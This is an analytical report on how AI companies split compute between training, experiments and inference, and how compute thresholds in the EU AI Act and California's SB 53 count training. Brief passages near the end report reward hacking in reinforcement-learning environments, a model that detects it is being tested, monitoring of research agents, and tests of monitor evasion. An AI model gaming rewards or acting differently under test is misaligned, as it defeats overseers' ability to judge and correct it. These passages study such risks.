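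Epoch AI then estimated how much of the $5 billion paid for final training runs. It had better evidence about the cluster used for GPT-4.5, the largest model of the period, than about the model's training FLOP, so it estimated the cost by multiplying chips, days and price. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100s running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. This gives a range of $130 million to $1.2 billion, with a middle value of about $390 million. Adding all the other models, including GPT-4o, the video generator Sora Turbo and the first reasoning models, brings the total to about $500 million.

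GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so this estimate mostly covers pre-training. It is a poor guide to what final runs cost when reinforcement learning is a large part of them.

### Converting FLOP into dollars

For most other models, Epoch AI starts from an estimate of FLOP and converts it. Its article on MiniMax and Z.ai gives the formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

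The first part is the number of chip-hours. Epoch AI uses the H800's peak of 9.89 × 10^14 FLOP per second, a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per hour, and utilisation of 15 to 35% for both pre-training and training on worked examples.

Reinforcement learning gets a lower figure because generation leaves chips idle. Epoch AI gives two different ranges for it, 5 to 20% in the main text and 1 to 10% in the appendix. The choice makes a large difference. The table shows what 10^24 FLOP would cost at $2 per chip-hour:

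| | At the lowest utilisation | At the highest utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (15 to 35%) | $3.7 million | $1.6 million |
| Reinforcement learning, main text (5 to 20%) | $11.2 million | $2.8 million |
| Reinforcement learning, appendix (1 to 10%) | $56.2 million | $5.6 million |

Epoch AI describes its simulation in the appendix, so the range given there is probably the one that produced the results. That range also fits better with DeepSeek's R1-Zero, whose chips averaged about 2 to 4% of their peak.

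The same issue affects the OpenAI estimate, for which Epoch AI mentions only "standardized assumptions" about utilisation. It guesses that the reasoning models took between 1 and 30% as much computation as the models they were built on, presumably GPT-4o and its smaller version. GPT-4o took 1 to 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If the reasoning models together used 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP, about the middle of both ranges, they would cost $3 million at 25% utilisation and $22 million at 3%. Neither would change the $500 million total for final runs by much. At the top of both ranges, 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP would cost $34 million at 25% utilisation and $281 million at 3%. The higher cost would raise final runs from about 7% of OpenAI's compute spending to about 11%.

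Epoch AI calculated error bars with a Monte Carlo simulation, repeating the calculation 50,000 times with inputs drawn at random from their ranges. Each repetition uses the same chip price and utilisation for all of a company's models. This is sensible, because a company that pays a high price for chips pays it for every model. It also means that errors don't cancel out when Epoch AI adds up the models, so the ranges stay wide.

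### MiniMax and Z.ai

MiniMax's and Z.ai's prospectuses state R&D compute spending directly, so Epoch AI only had to estimate the final training runs. It matched each year's spending to the models released in a 12-month period starting one quarter later, since a company pays for a model some months before releasing it.

| | R&D compute | Final runs as a share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% |
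| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |

MiniMax's share depends heavily on one product, a video generator called Hailuo 02. MiniMax hasn't published enough to calculate how much compute the model used, and Epoch AI estimates that it cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. The 12.2% figure is a lower bound because Epoch AI removed Hailuo's final runs but could not remove the experiments behind them.

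The periods these figures cover also need checking. In a separate breakdown, Epoch AI puts MiniMax's R&D compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025. The $141 million is supposed to cover those months plus the previous quarter, which would leave nothing for that quarter. If the true twelve-month figure were a third higher, the share for final runs would fall from 22.6% to about 17%. For Z.ai, the breakdown gives $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million for the previous half-year. Spending could have grown more than fivefold between the two periods, but that would be unusual.

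This weakens comparisons between the three companies but doesn't change the main finding that all of them spent most of their R&D compute on something other than final runs. Epoch AI expected companies behind the frontier to need fewer experiments because they can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits that expectation and Z.ai's share doesn't, but better data could change either result.

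These are also shares of spending rather than of FLOP. Experiments tend to have lower utilisation than final runs because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting between runs. If experiments ran at 15% utilisation and final runs at 30%, final runs that took 10% of the money would account for 18% of the FLOP. But a final reinforcement-learning run made up largely of rollouts can have lower utilisation than the experiments around it, so its share of the money could exceed its share of the FLOP.

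### The budget for rollouts and synthetic data

Epoch AI counts a released model's rollouts as part of its final run but excludes synthetic data. Two companies that generate the same amount of text to improve a model can therefore have quite different shares for final runs, depending on whether the text came from reinforcement learning or from a teacher model.

| Generated text | Budget it falls under |
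|---|---|
| Rollouts that trained a released model | Final training run |
| Rollouts in experiments | Other R&D |
| Synthetic data | Other R&D |
| Answers to customers | Inference |
| Answers to customers that the company later trains on | Inference |

Generating the data for Microsoft's phi-4, for example, took about a quarter as much computation as pre-training the model, and all of that data-generation computation would count as "other R&D". A reader who takes that category to mean failed experiments and abandoned models will overestimate how much of it a competitor could avoid, because anyone following the same recipe would also have to generate the data or get it from someone who had.

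The accounts don't show how much R&D compute goes to generating text. A hypothetical company might spend half its compute budget on serving and half on R&D, with a fifth of the R&D half going to reinforcement learning. If rollouts take 66 to 91% of reinforcement-learning time, as in the runs timed by academic groups, they use 7 to 9% of the whole budget. Counting them as inference raises inference's share of the company's compute from 50% to between 57 and 59%, before including any synthetic data.

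### Anthropic's split in 2025

The first estimate for Anthropic came from press reports. The Information had reported that the company spent $4.1 billion training its models in 2025 and had a gross margin of 40% on revenue of $4.5 billion. Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the product, so Epoch AI took the other 60%, or $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference.

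The $2.7 billion figure counts every direct cost as computation, so it would be too high if those costs included things like customer support. It would be too low if Anthropic recorded the cost of free users elsewhere. Epoch AI calls its Anthropic estimates "somewhat speculative".

The same breakdown covers the Chinese companies, and OpenAI's 2024 figures can stand beside them:

| | R&D compute | Inference | R&D share |
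|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 74% |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 60% |
| MiniMax, January to September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 79% |
| Z.ai, January to June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 95% |

Z.ai's 95% R&D share mostly reflects its low sales, which were $27 million for the half-year. A high R&D share can mean either that a company is investing heavily in new models or that it has few customers.

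### One line for compute in Anthropic's prospectus

Anthropic published more official figures when it prepared to sell shares to the public. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October and added third-quarter results a week later in *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Analysts have concentrated on an expense called "compute and infrastructure". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) gives the total for the first half of 2026, and *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, reports $9.863 billion for the third quarter alone.

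Analysts compare this expense with revenue. The first two quarters' expenses in this table follow from the half-year total and the second quarter's ratio:

| 2026 | Revenue | Compute and infrastructure | Revenue per dollar of compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | $1.40 |
| Second quarter | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | $2.08 |
| Third quarter | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | $1.72 |

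The ratio was about $0.40 in early 2025, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). Lorica treats the rise since then as a sign that the business's economics are improving, and adds that the costs include training new models. Sacra likewise warns that the ratio includes costs beyond serving customers and is not a gross margin. Neither Lorica nor Sacra separates training costs from serving costs or says where Anthropic records its staff's use of Claude.

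The ratio can't show how much Anthropic spends on better models unless the computing expense is split between serving and development. If serving took 40% of the third-quarter expense, the gross margin, counting only computation, would have been 77%, and Anthropic would have spent $5.9 billion on development. If serving took 80%, the margin would have been 53% and development would have cost $2 billion. The ratio is $1.72 in both cases. It also rises whenever a company trains less, even if serving customers costs the same.

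According to the filing, compute and infrastructure cost $4.4 billion in the first nine months of 2025, so Epoch AI's estimate of $6.8 billion for the whole year would require $2.4 billion in the last quarter. That falls between the average of about $1.5 billion for the earlier quarters and the $3.4 billion that followed. The total therefore looks about right, but these figures don't test its split into $4.1 billion and $2.7 billion.

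*Why Anthropic's 85% Margin Is a Reality Check for Skeptics*, by Palazzolo in The Information, gives a much higher margin. Only 45% of first-half revenue remained after all compute expense, so an 85% margin for that period would have to exclude most of that expense. If it was the margin on serving customers, serving cost about $2.4 billion in the first half, or 27% of the compute expense, and the other 73% went to training, research and internal use. That would be a higher R&D share than Epoch AI's 60% for 2025, at a time when sales were growing very fast. This split can't be calculated if the margin covered only some products or customers.

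### Expenses and chip-hours

Even if a company split its compute expense between training and inference, the split would not directly show how much computation each used, because the price of a chip-hour varies. *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO* (Strauss and O'Reilly, 2026) reports that Anthropic's compute costs rose 77% from the second quarter to the third. About $5 billion of the third-quarter total was for short-term capacity, priced well above the company's long-term contracts. Assuming the short-term capacity cost twice as much per chip-hour, Anthropic's chip-hours rose by only about a third. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) links the same purchases to the quarter's loss.

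Until recently, Anthropic mostly bought computing services from cloud companies and recorded the expense as the capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom. Strauss and O'Reilly explain that accountants treat these leases more like investments and spread the costs over time. Anthropic's expense for a year is therefore not a measure of the computation it used that year, as was also the case with OpenAI's amortised research compute in 2024.

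Contracts for future capacity are larger, at $895.4 billion in the November amendment. Forlini (2026) had reported a smaller sum in October in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*. Sacra puts the amount due within twelve months of September 2026 at $69.8 billion. None of this money is tied to either training or serving. Anthropic typically signs contracts 12 to 18 months ahead, before it knows how much capacity its customers will want, and chips that customers don't use can go to research, as DeepSeek's do at night. For such a company, the split between training and serving budgets depends partly on sales.

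### Calls for token counts

Strauss and O'Reilly, who run a research project on AI companies' disclosures, argue that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) should ask Anthropic to fill two gaps in its disclosures.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell Anthropic computing power and also distribute its models. More than 40% of Anthropic's revenue comes through their cloud marketplaces, but the company doesn't disclose how much it pays each of them or earns through each. Strauss and O'Reilly think existing SEC rules could largely close this disclosure gap.

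Anthropic also doesn't report how many tokens it processes for customers, its revenue and costs per token, how much of its contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, or how much of that capacity is in use. Strauss and O'Reilly point out that oil and gas producers have to report their output, average price and average production cost using common definitions. They want the same for AI companies, including a common definition of a token.

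Token counts would also help outsiders estimate Anthropic's R&D compute, which they now have to infer from a reported margin. Multiplying the tokens served by the cost per token gives the cost of serving, and subtracting that from the compute expense leaves everything else. But this calculation would not isolate the activities that blur the line between training and inference. It would count an answer to a customer as serving even if Anthropic later trained on it, and it would put rollouts, synthetic data and internal use of Claude together in the remainder. Separate counts for these activities would be far more informative.

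Strauss and O'Reilly's case for investors is strong because anyone buying the shares has to judge whether $895 billion of capacity will earn a return. One objection is that if Anthropic published its cost per token, customers and competitors would know how far it could cut its prices. That objection applies less to annual totals for development and serving, which MiniMax and Z.ai have already published in some form.

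A narrower complaint is that Anthropic left its third-quarter results out of the first filing to hide them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, replied that Anthropic was not equipped to prepare full statements to the required standard within 26 days of the quarter's end, and correctly predicted that an amendment would include them. The reply doesn't address token counts or the division of compute.

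### OpenAI's accounts for 2025

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 were leaked. The journalist Ed Zitron reported them and the Financial Times verified them, according to *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, a newsletter analysis by capefearadvisors. Revenue was $13.07 billion and costs were $34 billion, which left an operating loss of $20.92 billion. Close to half the costs, and about 81% of the cost of revenue, went to Microsoft.

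Close to half of $34 billion is about $17 billion. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) implies a similar amount for OpenAI's whole compute budget that year, since it puts the 2026 budget at about $50 billion, roughly triple that year's amount. The match is weaker confirmation than it looks, because OpenAI may pay Microsoft for things other than computation and can rent chips from other suppliers. We also can't tell from a payment to a supplier whether the chips trained a model or served one.

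Epoch AI estimates that R&D's share of OpenAI's compute fell from about three-quarters in 2024 to about half in 2025, with inference making up the rest. R&D spending still grew, from $5 billion to roughly $8 billion, but inference spending grew faster, from $1.8 billion to a similar level.

### Research agents inside OpenAI

AI companies now also use inference on a large scale to run their own models as research assistants. At OpenAI, agents write code, launch experiments and watch training runs. No customer pays for this work, and its output is neither a rollout nor synthetic data if no model trains on it. The agents are running inference, but their compute counts as R&D if it is classified by purpose.

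OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) describes how quickly this use has grown. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the top tenth used more than $7,000. Mink, in *OpenAI's research agents show how frontier labs could compound their advantage*, points out that OpenAI's own costs can't be worked out from these prices. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that the heaviest users had reached $23,000 a day by November. Over 250 working days, $600 a day is $150,000 and $23,000 a day is almost $6 million, so the heaviest users' agents may cost more than the researchers do.

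The growth rate is more striking than the level. Emberson fitted a trend to researchers' use, valued at the same prices, and found that it was doubling roughly every month (*Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*). An earlier OpenAI publication, *how agents are transforming work*, supports this with a different measure. It reports that median token use in the company's research department was 56 times higher in June 2026 than in November 2025, which works out to one doubling about every five weeks.

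As a rough calculation, suppose OpenAI has 1,000 researchers, of whom 900 use $600 of inference a day and 100 use $7,000. At August's rate, they would use $310 million a year, about 0.6% of a $50 billion budget. Five more monthly doublings would bring that to $9.9 billion a year, or 20%. Such growth can't continue for long, and the true cost is probably below the listed price, but researchers' inference use, negligible in the summer, could be a significant part of R&D compute within a year.

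It is harder to judge how much research the agents produce. OpenAI's agents run for 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every workday of its research staff, but as Mink explains, that measures how long they run and is weak evidence of what they achieve. More than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours needed a person to step in. Experiments per researcher reached a record in August, but OpenAI also had more computation available then, so the agents may not be the main cause. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November follow-up under the same main title, treats agent use as an input to research and compares it with the cost of human labour. That seems right, because a company buys agents' time for much the same reason as it hires engineers, and the cost is only partly comparable with that of a training run.

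OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models' activity for safety takes about 20% as much inference as the activity itself, though this varies a lot between workloads. If the agents' compute counts as R&D, the compute used to monitor them should too.

Accounts that put all inference in one category would hide this spending within the cost of answering customers. The question is at least as important for Anthropic. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as a plan built around "closing the loop", or using Claude to build better versions of Claude. If the plan works, internal inference could become one of the main ways Anthropic uses computation to improve its models. A company can also train on its own researchers' sessions without asking customers for permission, which would make those sessions rollouts or training text as well.

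### Capability spending of 7, 71 or 74%

OpenAI's 2024 figures show how much the answer to a simple question depends on where one draws the line. The question is what share of the company's compute spending was capability spending. The table gives three answers, first with the total rounded to $7 billion and then with the $6.8 billion that the separate items add up to:

| What counts as capability spending | Amount | Share of $7 billion | Share of $6.8 billion |
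|---|---|---|---|
| Final training runs | $0.5 billion | 7% | 7% |
| All R&D compute | $5 billion | 71% | 74% |
| All R&D compute and a tenth of serving | $5.18 billion | 74% | 76% |

The 7% and 71% figures rest on the same estimates but use different definitions, so even complete data on OpenAI's chip use would not settle which to choose. The 7% figure suits estimates of what it would cost to repeat the final runs with the recipe and synthetic data already in hand, while the 71% figure also covers what OpenAI paid to find the recipe. For estimating how much AI spending advances the frontier, the larger figure is clearly better, because the final runs would not have been possible without the experiments.

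The step from 71 to 74% depends mainly on the assumption that a tenth of the serving bill, $180 million, also produced text that OpenAI used for training. There is no public evidence for that fraction. The step also depends on how training costs are defined, because an analyst who counts only the extra cost of training would add nothing, as with Cursor's sessions. The step is only slightly larger than the effect of rounding $6.8 billion up to $7 billion.

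Missing data is a bigger problem within the first two rows. Depending on the assumptions about GPT-4.5 alone, its final run could have taken anywhere from 2 to 17% of the year's compute spending. The 71% is probably too high if capability spending is defined strictly, because some R&D makes models cheaper or serves a separate product. Epoch AI's estimate includes GPT-4o mini and Sora Turbo, for example. If a fifth of R&D compute went to such work, capability spending would fall to $4 billion, or 57% of the year's compute spending. OpenAI could settle the amount by publishing its internal categories, but analysts would still have to decide whether a cheaper model counts as progress.

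By 2025, serving took about half of OpenAI's compute. Counting a tenth of the serving bill as capability spending, as before, would raise capability spending from 50 to 55% of the total. The same assumption adds less than three percentage points in 2024.

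## The EU AI Act: which computation counts as training

A law that applies above a certain amount of training computation needs one definition of training for everybody. The European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a "systemic risk". The provider of such a model must notify the European Commission, test the model for dangers, report serious incidents and secure the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. A provider can contest the presumption, and the Commission can also designate models that fall below the threshold.

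The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) add a lower threshold. A model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Its provider then has lighter duties, such as documenting the model and publishing a summary of the training content. The Commission chose 10^23 FLOP as the typical compute for training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data, which is about 17 trillion tokens by the 6N rule.

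Exceeding the lower threshold indicates that a model is general-purpose but doesn't prove it. For example, a model that can only play chess isn't general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. The guidelines don't bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

### What a provider has to add up

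Under recital 111 of the Act, total training computation includes computation used for activities meant to improve a model's capabilities before deployment, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. PPC Land describes the guidelines' test as whether computation contributes directly to updating the model's parameters, and gives the same three examples.

Rollouts pass both tests. The trainer calculates each weight update from them, and the developer generates them to improve the model.

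It is harder to say whether generating discarded text counts as training. When all attempts at a task get the same score and the trainer drops them, they don't change any weights, so it is debatable whether they contributed directly. But the developer had to generate them to find out they were useless, and did so to improve the model. The recital's emphasis on purpose therefore favours counting them.

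Customer sessions raise the opposite problem. When Cursor trains on code its model wrote for a customer, that code contributes directly to an update, but the model wrote it after deployment and mainly to serve the customer.

According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the legal blog Technology's Legal Edge, providers of distilled models must include the computation used to train the original teacher model. The same applies to quantised models, which store their parameters at lower precision. A company therefore can't avoid the rules by releasing only a small copy of a large model.

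Extending this rule to a teacher model that only generated training text could greatly increase a model's compute total. Microsoft's phi-4 took about 10^24 FLOP, including its synthetic data, but adding the training of its teacher, GPT-4o, would put it above 10^25. That would stretch the rule considerably, since phi-4 isn't a smaller version of GPT-4o.

Providers can estimate total training compute from their hardware or from the model's architecture. A hardware-based estimate multiplies the number of chips by their running time, peak speed and utilisation. An architecture-based estimate uses the number of parameters and tokens, as the 2N and 6N rules do. The two should roughly agree for pre-training. For reinforcement learning, the hardware-based estimate can be far off if the provider assumes the wrong utilisation. At 30% utilisation, R1-Zero's 101,000 chip-hours would come to about 1.1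 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly 8 to 18 times the architecture-based estimate.

### The US order, California's law and Epoch AI's database

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP, ten times the EU's. According to an article by Epoch AI and policy researchers at Google DeepMind, the order counted the combined compute of pre-training and post-training but left out compute used to generate synthetic data.

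The order also had a threshold for data centres, which *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) gives as a theoretical maximum of 10^20 FLOP per second. About 100,000 H100s would reach it at 16-bit precision. This threshold depended on the chips' maximum speed, so it applied even if they were used only to serve customers, and nobody had to classify the computation as training or inference.

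California's SB 53, passed in 2025, also uses a threshold of 10^26 operations. It counts the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Generating rollouts is part of reinforcement learning, so the natural reading is that this compute counts. The law doesn't list synthetic data. New York's RAISE Act has the same threshold, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

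Many people use Epoch AI's estimates to judge which models exceed a compute threshold, but these estimates also leave out the compute used to generate synthetic data. A European regulator who relied on them would underestimate the training compute of models trained on a lot of synthetic text.

### A model on both sides of 10^26

Consider an invented model whose pre-training took 8 × 10^25 FLOP. Its reinforcement learning took 0.9 × 10^25 for weight updates and 1.5 × 10^25 for rollouts, and generating its synthetic data took 1 × 10^25. Whether it crosses a threshold of 10^26 depends on the rule:

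| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training and weight updates | 8.9 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training, weight updates and rollouts | 10.4 × 10^25 | Yes |
| Pre-training, weight updates, rollouts and synthetic data | 11.4 × 10^25 | Yes |

SB 53 and Epoch AI's rule give 10.4, and the EU's list of activities gives 11.4. The US order would also have given 10.4 if post-training included rollouts. A developer who argued that generating rollouts was inference would have counted 8.9 and avoided the order's reporting requirements.

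Excluding discarded text from the count can reverse the result again. Under the 2N and 6N rules, these figures imply that the trainer used only one rollout in five, so the rollouts it used account for 0.3 × 10^25 FLOP. If the developer threw away half the synthetic data, counting all four activities but excluding discarded text gives 9.7 × 10^25 FLOP, which puts the model below the threshold.

The model is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP under every counting rule in the table. The broadest count is 28% higher than the narrowest. For other models with the same proportions, the choice of rule would change the outcome only if the narrowest count were between 78% and 100% of the threshold.

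That range widens as reinforcement learning grows. If the developer halved the pre-training and tripled the reinforcement learning, the three totals would be 6.7, 11.2 and 12.2 × 10^25 FLOP. The broadest count would be 82% higher than the narrowest, and nearly all of the difference would come from rollouts.

### Equal weight for unequal FLOP

Even a complete count of training compute gives a FLOP of reinforcement learning the same weight as a FLOP of pre-training. Writers from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind object that reasoning training has recently improved models much more per FLOP. From GPT-4o to o1, scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond and from 50% to 95% on the hardest problems in a mathematics test. The writers argue that using o1's small amount of extra training compute for more pre-training would have changed almost nothing.

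Part of o1's improvement came from thinking longer about each question, so the comparison does not fully isolate the effect of training. The comparison also depends on Epoch AI's guesses about o1's base model and compute. DeepSeek's R1-Zero also used more tokens on each problem as training went on, but its compute is better known. Its large gain on AIME came from reinforcement learning that added at most about 0.4% to the FLOP total. A regulator looking only at that total could not have distinguished R1-Zero from its base model, and both were well below 10^25 FLOP.

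Low utilisation adds to the distortion. At $2 an hour for an H800, $225 million pays for about 10^26 FLOP of pre-training at 25% utilisation, but only 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning at the 3% typical of R1-Zero. A company that moves its budget from pre-training to reinforcement learning can therefore spend just as much, improve its model more and report far fewer FLOP.

Nobody knows how much extra weight to give reinforcement learning. Its benefit depends on how strong the base model is, and Khatri and colleagues found that the benefit levels off as compute increases. A weight based on o1 could be much too high for a model that has already had a lot of reinforcement learning.

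The paper also describes computation that the usual calculations omit. Some developers train separate reward models to score rollouts that a program can't check, and they may generate millions of answers for that training. Tools such as web search and a coding environment can also make a finished model more capable without further training.

Defenders of thresholds argue that a threshold only has to select the models that deserve a closer look, so a regulator doesn't need an exact measure of capability. Tests can then assess those models' capabilities. The most capable models will probably still come from the companies that spend the most on compute, so a rough count may be good enough. On this view, it hardly matters if the 10^26 threshold misclassifies the hypothetical model, as long as frontier models are clearly above it.

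Caputo is more worried about the EU's threshold. The Commission can designate any model it thinks poses a systemic risk, but it has limited staff and needs some way to decide which models to examine, so the threshold is likely to matter more than a presumption should. Caputo also doubted that "cumulative" computation would cover reasoning models without stretching the term. Counting rollouts resolves much of that doubt, but not the problem of unequal returns.

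### Claude models below 10^26

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and in many cases considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, clarified that this includes post-training. Vladimir Nesov, another commenter there, noted that "most" does not rule out that the largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more.

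The disclosure undermines the case for a threshold of 10^26 FLOPs, because it would miss some of the models it is meant to cover. McCandlish draws the same conclusion in IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do.

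Whether a model's training compute is "below 10^26" FLOP also depends on which computation is counted. If Anthropic left out the compute used to generate synthetic data, a model just under 10^26 by its count might be over it by the EU's method. Models that took considerably less compute would be under it either way.

Lowering the threshold would help for a time. Epoch AI and its co-authors accept that regular updates could account for better algorithms if pre-training were simply becoming more efficient. But they think updates are insufficient because the mix of training methods is also changing, and how those methods combine is poorly understood.

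### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

OpenAI has proposed measuring what pre-training achieves instead of how much computation it takes. The pre-training loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and perplexity is e raised to the loss. Perplexity is 1 for a perfect predictor and 2 for a model that gives every correct token a probability of one-half.

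In November, OpenAI's chief scientist argued in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) that developers should use this measure to compare models and inform shared safety standards. They could adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to pass each one until they were better at understanding and monitoring their models. Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, who lead OpenAI, made a similar appeal for agreed limits (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

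A limit on perplexity would remove some of the counting problems. Synthetic data that makes the base model a better predictor lowers the model's perplexity, regardless of who generated the text or how much of it they discarded. Developers can also measure perplexity before reinforcement learning begins, for an early warning.

Pachocki also published results for 13 OpenAI models, tested on company code that was not in their training data. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study by the research group METR, that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. This also counts against a prediction that Caputo and others took seriously in 2025, that progress in pre-training might be ending.

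But perplexity doesn't reflect anything that happens after pre-training. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, objects that it therefore leaves out at least half of what matters, and notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being nearly three years apart. Scores also depend on the test data and on how a model divides text into tokens, so they are hard to compare between companies.

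### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He had led the 2020 work on scaling laws with McCandlish. He praised OpenAI's openness and published the losses of Anthropic's own models, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit.

The first is that loss takes no account of reinforcement learning. 机器之心 reports the comparison Kaplan drew from OpenAI's models, using Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests:

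| | Pre-training loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A lower loss is better, so a limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Similarly, Anthropic's Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of about 0.279, while their scores on the index rose from 130 to 140.5.

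Kaplan's second objection is that developers could easily make the loss look worse than it should. For example, they could change how the learning rate falls at the end of pre-training or add a second training objective. Customers don't pay for low perplexity, so this would cost the company almost nothing. To make the model look worse on an index of capabilities, the company would have to sell a worse product or lie about its results.

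The third objection is about how companies would respond to a limit. Kaplan expects them to combine smaller, cheaper base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement-learning stage, where the limit wouldn't apply. Citing Anthropic's post, Lorica (2026) adds in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that companies could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

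The prediction about incentives is convincing because limiting one stage makes the other relatively more attractive. Doubling the hypothetical model's reinforcement learning would add 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP to its count under SB 53 but would not change its base model's perplexity.

Kaplan also argues that the shift would be dangerous, but the evidence for this is thinner. Anthropic runs thousands of reinforcement-learning environments, and a badly designed reward in any of them can teach a model to pursue a high score instead of the intended goal. Four recent Claude models scored better on automated tests for misaligned behaviour as their base models became stronger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2 (lower is better). Kaplan calls these results preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to detect that it was being tested. The tests also compared base models of different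 strength, and didn't examine what happens when a company compensates for a weak base model with more reinforcement learning.

OpenAI worries about the opposite risk, that a stronger base model can solve more problems without writing out its reasoning, which leaves less for people to monitor. Kaplan accepts this but thinks stronger base models would also be better monitors.

Pachocki's limits would also include measurements other than loss, which narrows the disagreement. Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add an index of capabilities after training, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI is speeding up research. Independent evaluators inside the companies would have access to unreleased models. With a capabilities index, regulators wouldn't have to decide whether rollouts count as training, but they couldn't apply the index until much of the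 training was over.

### Counting a company's total

Another approach is to limit the total compute a company uses to improve AI, without assigning it to individual models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose a definition for such a limit. The definition must work even when companies relabel their work to stay under the limit, and experts must be able to agree on how to apply it. Counting everything an AI company does would meet both requirements, but the company would then have no reason to put compute into safety research or public access to its models rather than into improving AI.

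They therefore allow some exclusions and prefer to count too much rather than too little. They also treat activities that need very little compute as negligible. A company-wide total would include discarded rollouts, and nobody would have to divide synthetic data among models. It would be harder to classify computation that serves an excluded purpose but also improves a model, as in the sessions that Cursor trains on. The preference for overcounting suggests including those sessions.

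## OpenAI's o1 and o3: gains from training against gains from longer thinking

The way rollouts are counted matters for forecasts of progress only if rollouts make models better. OpenAI's reasoning models improved both because reinforcement learning made their reasoning more reliable and because they wrote much more text before answering. A developer pays for the reinforcement learning once, but the extra text costs money every time a customer asks a question.

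Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, used OpenAI's charts in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025) to compare the gains from training with the gains from longer thinking. He concluded that reinforcement learning is an expensive way to improve a language model and will soon cost too much to scale much further. Several researchers disagree, and later evidence supports parts of both positions.

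### The slopes on OpenAI's charts

When OpenAI announced o1 in September 2024, it published two graphs of the model's accuracy on AIME. One plots accuracy against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other against the compute used to answer the questions. Both have logarithmic horizontal axes, so equal steps to the right multiply compute by the same factor. OpenAI left the numbers off these axes, but a later version of the chart shows that each covers about a hundredfold range.

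The points on both graphs lie close to a straight line, so Ord could read off how many percentage points each tenfold increase in compute adds. OpenAI's launch video for o3 has a similar graph for reinforcement learning, with another version of the test and a much wider range:

| | Increase in compute | Accuracy | Points per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
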